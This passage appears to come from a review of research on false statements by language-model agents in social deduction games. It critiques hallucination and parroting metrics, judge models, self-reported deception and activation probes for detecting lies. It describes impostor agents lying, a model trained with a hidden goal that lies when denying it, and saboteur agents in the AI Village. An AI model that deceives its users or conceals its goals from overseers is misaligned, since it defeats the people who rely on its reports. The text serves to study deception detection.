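Misread pictures could explain some of the errors, but they don't seem to be the main source. Yuan and colleagues tested this by running another 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every seat, using the same seeds but no pictures, and the spatial hallucination rate rose from 12.4% to 17.4%.

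The increase itself is weaker evidence because it comes from one model and 30 games. A simple possible explanation is that the text-only agents knew less about how the rooms connect, since the full map appears only as a picture. The other results changed little. The crew won 24 games instead of 23, and strictly unsupported accusations fell from 10.9% to 7.5%, which is still within the original interval.

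As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a comparable audit of later models. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, from July 2026, also uses the engine's record after a game ends, but it examines what agents believe and decide, not whether individual statements are true.

*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) counts inventions in a detective game where a language model voices the characters. When the model improvised freely, 17.80% of its replies contained at least one critical hallucination, such as an invented place or alibi witness. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 15.1% in *QUACK*, which is a share of claims rather than replies.

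### How much depends on the extractor

Human checks found few errors in the pipeline. An annotator reviewed 200 random claims, covering all five types, to see whether GPT-5.5 had extracted each one faithfully and whether the program's verdict was right, and 199 passed. GPT-5.5 had also found 220 of the 223 claims that the annotator listed in the 20 messages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates reflect the agents' behaviour rather than measurement noise.

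Another of their checks makes this hard to accept for spatial hallucination. They repeated the extraction on the games in which GPT-5.5 played every seat, but switched the extractor to Claude Opus 4.7. The spatial hallucination rate rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, although the agents' words and the logs were the same. This rise of nine percentage points exceeds the gap of just under six between the best and worst crew models. The breakdown of accusations barely changed.

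Some of the difference must come from what each extractor treats as a claim. GPT-5.5 extracted 60.4 claims per game and Claude extracted 71.6, but if GPT-5.5 finds almost 99% of claims, Claude should have found very few more. The 20 messages in the human check may have been unusually easy, or the annotator may have divided messages into claims much as GPT-5.5 does. Claude may also split one assertion into several.

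The additional claims are unlikely to account for the whole increase. If Claude found every claim GPT-5.5 had found and gave the same verdicts, and if the additional claims were spread evenly over the types, they would make up 16% of the total. About 70% of them would then have to be false to raise the overall rate to 21.4%.

More likely, the two extractors also recorded some of the same sentences differently, and descriptions of time are the easiest to record in different ways. A player who says it was in Storage earlier may be right about ticks 1 to 5 and wrong about ticks 6 to 8, and the program can check only the window it derives from the extractor's wording. An annotator could reasonably accept either reading, so two extractors could both pass the human check and still produce very different rates.

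Even so, agents do report things that never happened, since Diana was dead whichever model is used to read the message. The share of false spatial claims in these games is less certain, and could be one in eight or one in five. Using the same extractor for every model makes comparisons fairer, though it may still read some models' phrasing more accurately than others'.

The averages may also be distorted by games in which the impostor made no scorable claim. A checkable claim by an impostor is true, false, in the wrong room or a near miss. Near misses are very rare, so the impostors' rates of true and false claims should add up to almost 100%, apart from any wrong-room verdicts. They do when Claude is the impostor against GPT-5.5 crews (76.4% and 23.6%), but they add up to only 50% when it plays against Claude crews (38.8% and 11.2%). Wrong-room verdicts could explain that gap only if Claude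 got them for about half of its claims against Claude crews and for none against GPT-5.5 crews. It is more likely that games without a scorable claim were counted as zeros in both the true and false averages.

If Yuan and colleagues averaged the crew's results in the same way, the hallucination rates are too low wherever many games had no scorable claims. Claude's rates would be the most understated. When Claude's crews faced a Gemini impostor, 52.0% of their checkable claims were true and their spatial hallucination rate was 11.7%, which leaves more than a third unaccounted for. The two rates have slightly different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%, but for Gemini's crews the remainder is never more than 3%. If the missing third comes from games without scorable claims, the hallucination rate in the other games is about 18%, and Claude's advantage in that setting disappears.

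The same effect could explain part of the rise in GPT-5.5's rate against other models' impostors, because its games against itself also have a remainder of about 13%. All this is inferred from published averages, and someone could check it against the released logs.

### Grounds for an accusation

The program scores an accusation on two separate points: whether it names the real impostor, and whether the accuser had grounds for it. For the second, let $O(a)=1$ if the accuser in accusation $a$ had some first-hand basis, and $N(a)=1$ if another player had named the same target earlier in the meeting. Otherwise each is 0. The three groups of accusations described earlier then have these shares:

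$$D=\frac{\#\{a:O(a)=1\}}{\#\{a\}},\quad T=\frac{\#\{a:O(a)=0,\,N(a)=1\}}{\#\{a\}},\quad U=\frac{\#\{a:O(a)=0,\,N(a)=0\}}{\#\{a\}}.$$

Across all 270 games, 45.0% of accusations were directly observed ($D$), 43.4% were testimony-derived ($T$) and 11.5% were strictly unsupported ($U$). These are shares of the accusations pooled from all games, whereas the spatial hallucination rate is an average over games.

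The first version of the paper checked accusations only for a first-hand basis and reported that 53.5% were ungrounded. It described the agents as manufacturing suspicion. Its example was a crew member who had seen nobody and reasoned from the others' statements that the killer was "probably between Bob and Alice".

In the revised version, the testimony-derived and strictly unsupported shares total 54.9%, almost the same as before. The small difference probably comes from pooling the accusations. Only the rule for what counts as a failure has changed, not the agents' behaviour.

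The test for a first-hand basis is very lenient. An accuser passes if it saw the target doing anything at all, or if it called the meeting. A crew member who watched Blue complete a task and later accuses Blue therefore counts as having directly observed grounds, even though an innocent Blue would have looked the same. The 45.0% is best read as an upper limit on the share of accusations based on first-hand evidence.

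Accusations were more accurate than chance. Depending on the setting, 30% to 54% named the impostor, whereas a crew member choosing at random among four living companions would be right 25% of the time.

Checking whether another player has already named the target is also a poor test for parroting, because targets recur by chance. Suppose five survivors each speak once, ignore one another and accuse one of the other four at random. The chance that another player has already named the speaker's target is zero for the first speaker, 19% for the second, 34% for the third, 47% for the fourth and 58% for the fifth. On average, 32% of the accusations would repeat an earlier target by chance. If everyone speaks a second time under the same conditions, the average over both rounds is 51%.

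In the real games, 79% of the accusations without a first-hand basis (43.4 out of 54.9) came after the target had already been named. That is well above either chance figure, but players also have good reasons to converge on one suspect. One player may have compared the others' stories, following the strategy guide, while another may have copied the name. Telling these cases apart would require examining the reasons each player gave or rerunning the meeting without the earlier accusation.

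Better-grounded crews did not win more often. GPT-5.5's crews won the most games, 81.1%, with a spatial hallucination rate of 16.4%, while Claude's won 74.4% with a rate of 11.5%. GPT-5.5's crews did best against a Claude impostor, winning 28 of 30 games, yet 19.1% of their spatial claims in that setting were false and 16.2% of their accusations were strictly unsupported, the highest share in any setting.

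These crews ejected an average of one player per game, and 93% of the time it was the impostor, so they did not win by avoiding discussion. A group can evidently identify the impostor despite many false details, at least when the impostor is a weak player, as Claude was, winning only 13.3% of its games in that role. The impostor also sometimes survived a false statement. Across all settings, the groups ejected it after 75.2% of the meetings in which it had told a checkable lie.

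### False reports without a liar

In a hidden-role game, even a crew member's false report may be deliberate. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) studies agents with no motive to mislead each other. Two simulated household robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, have to complete a task together, such as moving certain objects to a shelf. They start in different rooms, and each knows only what it has seen but can message the other. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all much older than the ones in *QUACK*.

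Because the simulator records what each robot has seen, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür could sort every object, piece of furniture or room mentioned in a message by which robots had seen it. In the condition where sending a message used up one of the robot's steps, Sonnet's agents made 511 mentions. Both robots had seen the thing mentioned in 110 cases, only the sender in 59, only the receiver in 5, and neither in 337. The share that neither had seen ranged from 60% to 69% across conditions.

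Dongre and Hakkani-Tür label the last group "hallucinated or forecasted", so this figure is not a hallucination rate. A sensible plan often mentions things that nobody has found yet, and the instructions name objects before either robot has looked for them. In one episode that the paper prints as a success, the pair completed the whole task, yet two of the four mentions in a progress report fall in this group.

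The count also depends on how the researchers find the mentions. Their main method searches for the simulator's identifiers, such as "toy_pineapple_0", and misses ordinary phrases such as "the lamp". In a sample of 60 messages, it found 63 mentions, and 67% of them referred to things neither robot had seen. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, found 206 in the same messages, and 82% of those referred to things neither robot had seen.

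Single episodes are more informative than the totals. In one, the robots had to bring a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then move everything to the dining room. At the first step, one robot announced that it had moved the kettle, although it had not. Its partner had just failed to find the kettle in the kitchen but confirmed the move anyway at the next step. When the first robot then reported that it could not move the kettle because it did not know where to find it, its partner corrected it, repeating the false report back to it and insisting that this part of the task was already complete.

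The two robots then skipped the lamp and the backpack and completed none of the task, while robots that did not talk had completed 83% of it. The first announcement was a hallucinated claim, and the confirmation was a parroted one. Neither robot had anything to gain from misleading the other.

Talking generally made the robots less successful. With Sonnet, silent pairs completed 71% of their tasks, compared with 53% when sending a message used up a step and 41% when it didn't. Success fell even though messages nearly eliminated cases where both robots chose the same action at the same time. When messages didn't use up a step, the robots sent about three and a half times as many and often repeated nearly identical status updates.

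Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the lower success to references to things neither robot had seen. They compare the robots' belief sets $B_0$ and $B_1$, where each set contains everything the robot has seen or its partner has mentioned to it:

$$BC=\frac{|B_0\cap B_1|}{|B_0\cup B_1|}.$$

They then subtract the same overlap calculated only from what the robots saw for themselves. When sending a message used up a step, the difference was −0.15, as if talking had made the robots' beliefs less alike. Leaving out the things neither robot had seen changed the difference to +0.19.

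Part of this reversal follows from the definition. If both robots have seen the same ten objects and one of them mentions two that neither has seen, those two enter only the receiver's set. The overlap falls from 1 to 10/12, even if the sender also believes they exist. The measure therefore counts a shared false belief as a disagreement, whereas in the kettle episode the robots failed because they came to agree on something false.

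## Judging statements by transcript, self-report and internal signals

A trajectory shows where a player was, but Avalon has no rooms and so produces no trajectories. No game log records whether a speaker meant to mislead. Researchers who lack a trajectory or want to study intent have used a judge model to read the transcript, asked the speakers whether they were being honest, or examined the model's internal activity as it spoke. These methods treat honest mistakes very differently, and some count them as lies.

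### Comparing Avalon messages with the public record

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* uses a simplified version of Avalon with four good players, two evil ones and no special roles. A game has up to five missions, called quests, each with a team of two to four players. One secret vote against a quest makes it fail. A judge model compares what players say about past quests with the public record.

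The judge, GPT-4.1, receives one message at a time, along with the teams and results of earlier quests, the proposals and votes, and the team under discussion. It lists the factual assertions in the message, compares each with this record, and labels the message a hallucination if the record contradicts any of them. In the paper's example, a player called Kira says that the last quest failed with Jane on the team. The team was Paul and Sam, so the judge flags the message. Kira also calls Paul a good choice for the next team. The judge skips this as an opinion, although the quest's failure means that at least one of Paul and Sam must be evil.

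Several of the judge's instructions keep the count low. The judge ignores speculation and vague reports of experience, such as "I've had a good experience with Mia". It has to accept a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statement if that reading fits the record. It counts a message with three false assertions only once. During discussion of the first quest, it may not extract any claims about how other players have behaved, because nothing has happened yet that could support them. This rule excludes some of the clearest hallucinations, since a player who praises someone's reliability before the first quest is plainly inventing an experience, much like the Werewolf villager who remarked on how quiet Player 1 had been at night.

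The researchers applied the judge to every message from good agents in 40 games for each of six types of agent. Three types use GRAIL, the paper's own design, in which a separate probabilistic model estimates who is likely to be evil and a Llama 3.1 model writes the messages. The other three use DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller version of it for both tasks.

| Agent | Parameters (billions) | Messages | Flagged | Rate | Standard error (points) |
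|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL (Llama 3.1) | 405 | 1,121 | 103 | 9.19% | 1.36 |
| GRAIL (Llama 3.1) | 70 | 1,137 | 193 | 16.97% | 1.78 |
| GRAIL (Llama 3.1) | 8 | 1,094 | 278 | 25.41% | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 1,150 | 231 | 20.09% | 2.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 857 | 176 | 20.54% | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 726 | 237 | 32.64% | 2.53 |

The smallest models did worst in both designs. The paper attributes GRAIL's lower rates to better-grounded reasoning, but the prompts may also matter. GRAIL's prompt asks for a reaction to the proposed team and tells the agent to express uncertainty when unsure. The DeepSeek agent's prompt asks for an analysis based on the game's history. The rates are per message rather than per assertion, so an agent that asserts fewer facts in each message has fewer chances to get one wrong.

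Forgetting is unlikely to explain many of these errors. Both designs list the teams and results of all earlier quests in the prompt, so an agent that misstated them contradicted text it had just received. But GRAIL's agents don't receive the votes or conversations from earlier rounds, and may have made those up.

The judge agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 messages. The researchers had chosen the prompt that performed best on these same messages, so the judge's accuracy on new ones is probably somewhat lower. Four of the five disagreements were false alarms. If the judge raised four false alarms per hundred messages throughout, they would account for over 40% of the flags against GRAIL's largest model. Five disagreements are too few to correct the rates reliably, but judge errors could distort the lowest rate in the table most.

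This method has no category for lies and covers only good players, so it can't record an honest mistake as a lie. It could count a good player's deliberate falsehood as a hallucination, but good players have little reason to lie when they have no special roles to hide.

The judge also misses players who go along with bad suggestions. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Llama models in the second design, the 405-billion-parameter model won fewer games than the 70-billion one. They attribute this to good agents giving in when evil agents asked to join the team. The judge doesn't catch this because agreeing to such a request contradicts nothing in the record. It doesn't look for parroting either, and similar wording would be a poor sign of it here, because players running on the same model can produce nearly the same message without copying it. GRAIL's agents tended to repeat one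 another when they filled a whole team, which the researchers link to how little the model's output varies.

### Asking the speakers themselves

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) asked agents to report on their own honesty during 100 games of Werewolf. Each game had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately said whether the statement was deceptive and how confident it was in that answer. If the speaker said the statement was deceptive, it also classified the deception as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players judged the same statement without seeing the speaker's answer.

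Speakers labelled 69.4% of their own statements deceptive. The breakdown by role also shows the average share of other players who called a statement deceptive.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Called deceptive by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) | 49.8% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) | 60.5% |

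Villagers have no secret to protect, yet they labelled their statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers admitted to hedging and cautious omissions. Omission is a very broad category, since any short statement leaves something out. The researchers also acknowledge that asking agents to assess their own honesty may change how they behave. The 69.4% figure probably reflects how readily the model accepts the label more than how often it tries to mislead anyone.

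The published figures are also inconsistent. The table adds up to 235 deceptive statements out of 324, which is 72.5%. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not 100. The abstract mentions 7,320 statements. A breakdown by type covers 710 statements, and speakers labelled 426 of them (60%) as not deceptive. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but the table implies 76%. Someone would have to recount the released logs to find out which figures are right.

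A speaker that believes its own false report will label it honest, so self-report groups most hallucinations with the true statements. Some could still be labeled as lies, because *WOLF* defines fabrication as introducing entirely false information, without mentioning intent, and an agent that notices its mistake when questioned might choose that label. Speakers also give a reason for each label, which Agarwal and colleagues intend as a way to separate deliberate deception from mistakes and hallucinations. They don't break down their results by these reasons, and even if they did, the reasons would have the same weakness as the explanations that Xu and colleagues proposed asking werewolves to give.

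The other players' judgements add little. When observers called a statement deceptive, the speaker had given it the same label about 72% of the time. Speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so an observer guessing at random would do almost as well. On average, 40.1% of observers flagged a fabrication as deceptive, compared with 51.4% for a statement its speaker had labelled honest. This contradicts the paper's text, according to which observers catch fabrications more reliably. There were only 28 fabrications, so the difference may be chance, but these numbers give no evidence that agents notice when another player invents something.

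### Sorting deception by type

Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to classify 34,882 utterances from the meetings in their 1,100 Among Us games, first by speech act, meaning what a speaker does by saying something. A "representative" commits the speaker to the truth of a statement, for example that it saw Red in Storage just before the report. A "directive" tries to get others to do something, such as check Electrical. The other categories are promises, expressions of feeling, and declarations that change a situation by being spoken.

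Representatives, the category that includes reports a log could check, made up only 0.5% of crew members' utterances and 1.7% of impostors'. About 98% of all utterances were directives. Because each utterance received only one label, these figures don't establish that the agents almost never reported anything and so had little opportunity to hallucinate. If a player says that it saw Red leave Medbay and that everyone should vote for Red, a "directive" label leaves the sighting uncounted.

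The classification was also unstable. Gemini labelled the full set three times and gave only 40.9% of utterances the same label every time. If 98% had been labelled directives in each run, at least 94% would have received the same label all three times. At least one run must therefore have labelled far fewer utterances as directives, and the finding that almost none were factual claims may depend on how the researchers combined the runs.

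Milkowski and Weninger's second classification divides deception into three types. Falsification means stating something known to be false, concealment means withholding relevant facts, and equivocation means misleading others with vague or noncommittal language. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to interpret. They concluded from this that agents mislead mainly through vagueness.

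The study's published categories don't include one for honest statements, and it reports types of deception for crew members as well as impostors. Its example of equivocation is a player who says it was near Storage earlier but didn't really see what happened. An honest crew member with a poor record of the round would say much the same. The coding could therefore count an honest lack of information as deception, and the 91.2% may include many such cases.

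Falsification is hard to identify for a different reason. The coder would need to know both where the speaker was and whether the speaker knew the truth. Otherwise, it would record a misremembered room as a lie. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of 50 utterances, more than the 73% on which the two humans agreed with each other. But this is little evidence that it can identify falsification, because at a rate of 2.2%, a sample of 50 would contain about one case.

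Yuan and colleagues found that 22.1% of the impostors' claims that a program could check were false. That figure also can't be compared with the 2.2%, which is the share of utterances classified as deceptive.

Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections (a rank correlation of 0.57) and interpreted this as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. No type of deception reliably predicted who won.

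### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of what the model is processing or saying. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations $h$ from one layer at one token and computes

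$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples they have already labelled. A value of $p$ near 1 means the activations resemble those from the examples labelled deceptive. This could be useful in hidden-role games because a lie and a mistake may produce different activations even when the words are identical.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on text that involved an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest model, then tested them on game statements. The probes reached an AUROC of 95% to 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50%. They worked even without the reasoning the agent had written before speaking.

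The labels for this test came from GPT-4o-mini, which scored each agent's output from 1 to 10 for lying and deception. Crew members almost never lied according to these scores. The test therefore shows mainly that the probes can distinguish output GPT-4o-mini rated as deceptive from ordinary honest play. It doesn't show how they would score a crew member that sincerely but wrongly reports seeing Blue in Storage, which is the case that matters for hallucinated claims.

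*Telling FIBS* has a definition that seems to address this. Its probes look for knowing falsehoods, where a model $M$ asserts a statement $s$ in context $C$ while believing that $s$ is false:

$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s\mid C).$$

A sincere mistake should not qualify, because the model believes what it says. The definition can also cover a true statement if the speaker thinks it is false. For example, an impostor might try to lie about its whereabouts but accidentally name the right room. This would count as a knowing falsehood, even though checking the claim against the log would show it to be true.

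It is hard to establish what a model believes. Under one of the paper's criteria, a model counts as believing anything for which its context contains clear evidence. In the invented meeting, Green stayed in Storage but claimed to have seen Red enter Cafeteria. Green's prompt would contain a record of its time in Storage, so under this criterion Green believes it was there, and the false sighting counts as a lie even if Green misread the record. This is a sensible shortcut for short conversations that a capable model is unlikely to misread. In hidden-role games, however, misreading the record is one of the main suspected causes of false reports, and the shortcut would classify those mistakes as lies.

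The training data doesn't contain natural mistakes by crew members either. Crew members in the Among Us games rarely lied, so the researchers produced all 1,616 examples of false crew statements by having the same model replay a situation with an added instruction to assert a specific falsehood. The honest roles' falsehoods in the collection's Werewolf games were also produced under instruction. In one printed example, a crew member says it saw Blue use a vent to get from Admin to Electrical. Just before this, it considers in its written reasoning using the statement to mislead the others. A crew member that invents a sighting by mistake has no such plan, so a probe that detects these instructed lies may miss real hallucinations.

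Another experiment in *Telling FIBS* is more encouraging because the wording of the statements couldn't reveal which one was a lie. It used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. The most elaborate probe, a small network that reads several layers and many tokens at once, separated the denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, so it evidently picked up something about the model beyond the text of its answer. But the experiment compared a lie with a true statement, so it can't show whether the probe would separate a lie from a false statement that the model believes.

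A direct test would use false sightings from ordinary games, checked against a log. Researchers could compare the probe's scores for crew members' spontaneous errors with its scores for impostors' lies and for true reports. The errors should score like true reports if the probe detects an intention to mislead, and like lies if it detects a conflict between the statement and the prompt.

Researchers would still need some evidence of belief to identify which crew statements are sincere. *Telling FIBS* has another criterion that could help, based on what the model says once the incentive to lie is removed. In a game, a researcher could return to the moment before the statement, tell the agent that its answer won't affect the vote, and ask where it was. If the agent still names the wrong room, it is probably mistaken. If it now names the right room, it may have been lying, although the new question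 could also have made it read its record more carefully.

### Two cases that the counts would miss

Some invented claims are about the game's rules rather than the speaker's movements or the public record. Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more elaborate, and every player has a character with its own power. In one game where Claude models played every character, a player called Emily argued for executing Susan, who had claimed to be the Investigator, a character that receives information about the evil team. Susan's information pointed to Emily. Emily replied by citing a nonexistent rule that real Investigators always receive true information about Emily's character, even when poisoned. Three other good players repeated this in nearly the same words as a reason to vote against Susan, and accepted it without question in their private reasoning.

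Susan was the Demon, the main evil character, so the vote was correct and the good team won. A measure of voting accuracy would record a success. A check of locations and sightings would have nothing to test, even though one player had invented a rule and three had parroted it. The others may have trusted Emily because her character's power had already proved that she was on their side.

In another game, the Demon deliberately misstated how a character's power worked. Nobody believed the lie, but the first player to object made an honest mistake in explaining why it was false, and the others repeated that mistake. Both episodes come from a set of a few dozen games and don't show how often such episodes occur.

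The second case comes from the AI Village, where language-model agents each have their own computer and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes twelve agents building a role-playing game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the game without being caught. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

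Mistakes caused trouble from the start. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated a die roll, and other agents made clumsy errors that more capable agents could take for sabotage. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with the accusation, and the group unanimously voted GPT-5 out. GPT-5 apologised, although it was not a saboteur.

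Tekofsky describes DeepSeek as searching for any evidence against GPT-5. The script was real and DeepSeek had looked at it, so the lenient test that Yuan and colleagues use would probably class its accusation as directly observed. Anyone who accused GPT-5 later in the meeting could at least cite an earlier accusation. No accusation would then count as strictly unsupported, even though the whole case rested on one agent's interpretation of blank space.

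## Experiments that change the agents' memory and rules for speaking

One way to find out what causes false claims is to change part of an agent, play the game again and see whether the claims become rarer. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor gave the agents a more orderly memory, had a program check their messages before anyone else could read them, and ran meetings in stages. With all the changes in place, 7.8% of the crew's utterances in meetings counted as hallucinations and 8.4% as parroting. Without the check on messages, the rates were 26.3% and 24.9%.

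Mirakhor wanted to measure how well impostors deceive, and found that careless mistakes by both sides were distorting the results. Mirakhor changed the agents' memory and rules for speaking to keep these mistakes out of the measurements, not to improve the agents, so the experiments were not designed to isolate causes. They still offer some of the most direct evidence on whether poor memory leads agents to invent things.

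### A separate record of what the agent saw

AmongUs-X builds on the simulator of Chi and colleagues, in which each agent keeps a free-form summary of the game and rewrites it at every step. Mirakhor replaced the summary with a form called the World State Ledger. The model fills in the form on every turn outside meetings, and the simulator stores it and puts it into the agent's later prompts. A crew member's form has five fields:

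- the agent's current room and the players in it
- the rooms it has visited since the last meeting, with times
- suspicion scores for the other players, based on their routes, their progress on tasks and how close they were to a body
- the agent's current task and where to do it
- any killing or use of a vent that the agent witnessed, as confirmed by the simulator.

Impostors have a similar form, but with a plan for deception instead of the witnessed crimes. The plan lists the room the impostor will claim to have been in, the player it wants to frame and its next victim.

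The form is limited to 80 words. In a game with seven players, the suspicion scores alone could require 18 entries, so the model has to leave things out. The model can also write the wrong room on the form, and the mistake then appears in its next prompt.

The agent also has a "Hard Memory" that doesn't depend on its own notes. It lists the rooms the agent occupied, the players it met there and the crimes it witnessed, all verified by the simulator. A separate "Social Memory" contains the meeting transcript, with each statement labelled by speaker and marked as unverified hearsay. Earlier designs mixed both kinds of information in one text. An agent may claim to have been in a room, or to have seen someone there, only if the room appears in its Hard Memory. It may deny that someone was in a room only if it was there itself at the time.

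The simulator also helps listeners. It checks statements such as "I was in Admin at T2" against its log of who was where, then labels them in the listeners' prompts as a detected lie or as confirmed, or adds nothing. A label based on the full log can give listeners information that none of them could have observed, and a lie about an alibi is strong evidence against the speaker. The labels can therefore hint at hidden roles, although Mirakhor writes that the changes do not leak them. An honest crew member who names the wrong room would receive the same label as a lying impostor. In games where one model played every role, crew members on average suspected the impostor more after a meeting than before it, for all 21 models tested. The labels may help explain why the impostors deceived so poorly.

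### Checking a message before the group reads it

A program called the Speaking Score validator scores each message before it reaches the other players. It searches for particular word patterns and compares some of them with the log. If the total score is negative, the simulator rejects the draft and prompts the model for a new one, identifying the rule the draft broke. The model gets two more attempts. If all three drafts fail, the simulator accepts the highest-scoring one and logs a warning.

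Four kinds of statement cost points:

| Violation | What the program looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray vision | The speaker says it was in a room, saw someone there, or that someone was not there, but never visited the room | −100 |
| Meta-gaming | The speaker mentions how the simulator works, or uses terms such as "timestep" or "T1" | −50 |
| Self-incrimination | An impostor admits to killing or using a vent, or says it was where the killing happened | −50 |
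| Spatial non sequitur | The speaker argues that since it was in one room, another player was not in a different room | −20 |

A message gains points if it mentions evidence. Reporting a killing that the speaker really saw is worth 20 points, and naming a companion and a room that match the log is worth 12. A reported sighting earns 5 points, an admission of uncertainty 2 and a statement of agreement 1. These points matter only if they offset a penalty or decide which of three failed drafts the simulator accepts. They can offset the penalty for a non sequitur but not the penalty for X-ray vision, because the points for evidence add up to at most 86.

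The simulator helps impostors lie. After each killing, it picks an alibi room where the impostor could plausibly have been doing one of its fake tasks. At each meeting, it lets the impostor choose whether to give an alibi, frame a crew member, or claim to have seen the victim alive elsewhere. The X-ray rule as published would reject the alibi, since the impostor never visited the room, but the program has access to the simulator's chosen alibi and presumably makes an exception. With the check on, which blocks false reports from crew members, 54.6% of the impostors' utterances contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% when it was off.

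The rules are much cruder than a comparison with the full trajectory. The table below applies them to sentences players could have said in the earlier fictional meeting. Green spent that whole round in Storage, and Pink was there too at first. Red killed Yellow in Medbay and then walked to Cafeteria, where Blue saw Red arrive. The scores assume that the program recognises these wordings.

| Draft | Speaker | True? | Score | Result |
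|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw Red in Cafeteria" | Green | No | −95 | Rejected |
| "I saw Red in Storage" | Green | No | +5 | Accepted |
| "I was with Pink in Storage, so Pink was not in Medbay" | Green | Yes | −88 | Rejected |
| "I saw Red in Cafeteria at T3" | Blue | Yes | −45 | Rejected |
| "The impostor is Red", after others have accused Red | Pink | Yes | 0 | Accepted |

Green's false sighting in Storage passes because the X-ray rule checks only whether the speaker has ever visited the room, not whether Red was there. Green's sound inference about Pink fails because Green never went to Medbay. Blue's accurate report fails because it gives the time in the simulator's own notation, even though Mirakhor uses that notation in the example of a claim that the simulator verifies for listeners. Pink's parroted accusation passes because no rule checks for repetition.

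Mirakhor acknowledges that a program based on word patterns can miss faulty claims and reject valid ones, and suggests that a trained model could do better.

### Meetings in three stages

In the original simulator, players received nearly the same prompt in every round of discussion. They copied each other's accusations and asked the same questions again. Mirakhor replaced this with three stages, in each of which every living player speaks once:

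- **Testimony.** Players say where they were and what they saw, in two to four sentences, and may not accuse anyone.
- **Accusation and defence.** Players compare the testimonies and point out contradictions. They must answer earlier questions and may not repeat them word for word.
- **Final arguments.** Players say how they intend to vote and point out questions that nobody has answered. They may not make new accusations.

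The simulator also gives each player a role in the discussion based on its evidence. A player who witnessed a crime acts as prosecutor, and one who knows only where others were acts as detective. A player with little to report is a bystander and mainly describes its own movements. An accused player defends itself, or makes a counter-accusation if it has eyewitness evidence against its accuser.

If several players have the same part, the simulator assigns them different speaking styles, such as "methodical" or "emotional". Mirakhor intends this to reduce parroting. But players can still repeat one another's claims in different words, so a measure based on wording could show less parroting even if the players rely on one another as much as before.

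The published comparison of meetings with and without stages covers only how the groups voted, not how often agents parroted claims, and its results conflict. According to Mirakhor's text, removing the stages lowered ejection accuracy by 21.6 points, from 76.2% to 54.5%. In the accompanying chart, "ejection success" falls much less, from 40.2% to 33.3%, and the rate of skipping rises from 37.3% to 47.3%.

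The chart suggests that the stages may not have improved the groups' judgement at all. If skipping means ending a meeting without ejecting anyone, and success means ejecting an impostor, then groups with stages ejected someone in 62.7% of meetings and an impostor in 40.2%. That makes 64% of their ejections correct, compared with 63% without stages. On this reading, the stages made groups more willing to eject someone but hardly any better at choosing whom. This is consistent with Mirakhor's explanation that crews without stages failed to commit to an ejection.

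### Does better memory stop the inventions?

Mirakhor ran an ablation, an experiment that removes a component of a system to see what it contributes. It compared the full system with one whose agents had no memory and one whose agents had only a free-form memory. The table combines these results with those for the message check. The full system has the same rates in both sets of results, so the memory rates are presumably also shares of the crew's utterances in meetings, as the message-check rates were.

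| Version | Hallucination | Parroting |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Free-form memory | 64.5% | 24.6% |
| Structured memory, message check off | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| Full system | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The memory comparison also includes "false fires", with 0.27 per game without memory, 0.33 with free-form memory and 0.17 in the full system. Mirakhor does not define the term, which could refer to crew members whom the group wrongly ejected or to false alarms, so these numbers are not usable as evidence.

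Mirakhor also does not report which models played the ablation games, how many games there were, or the rule for scoring an utterance as hallucinated or parroted. The benchmark's 8,718 games do not supply these details, because they all compare models within the full system. The differences between the rows are large, but readers cannot tell how far they would hold for other models.

Agents with free-form memory hallucinated about as often as those with none, which suggests that having a memory isn't enough to reduce hallucination. A summary can record what the agent thinks of the other players but leave out the rooms it walked through, so the agent may have to guess when asked for its route in a meeting. The original memory was supposed to keep agents coherent over a long game, but an agent can still give a coherent account that includes a room it never entered.

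Parroting followed a different pattern, falling from 38.0% without memory to 24.6% with free-form memory. Notes may reduce parroting because they give an agent something to draw on in a meeting besides what others have just said, even if some of the notes are wrong.

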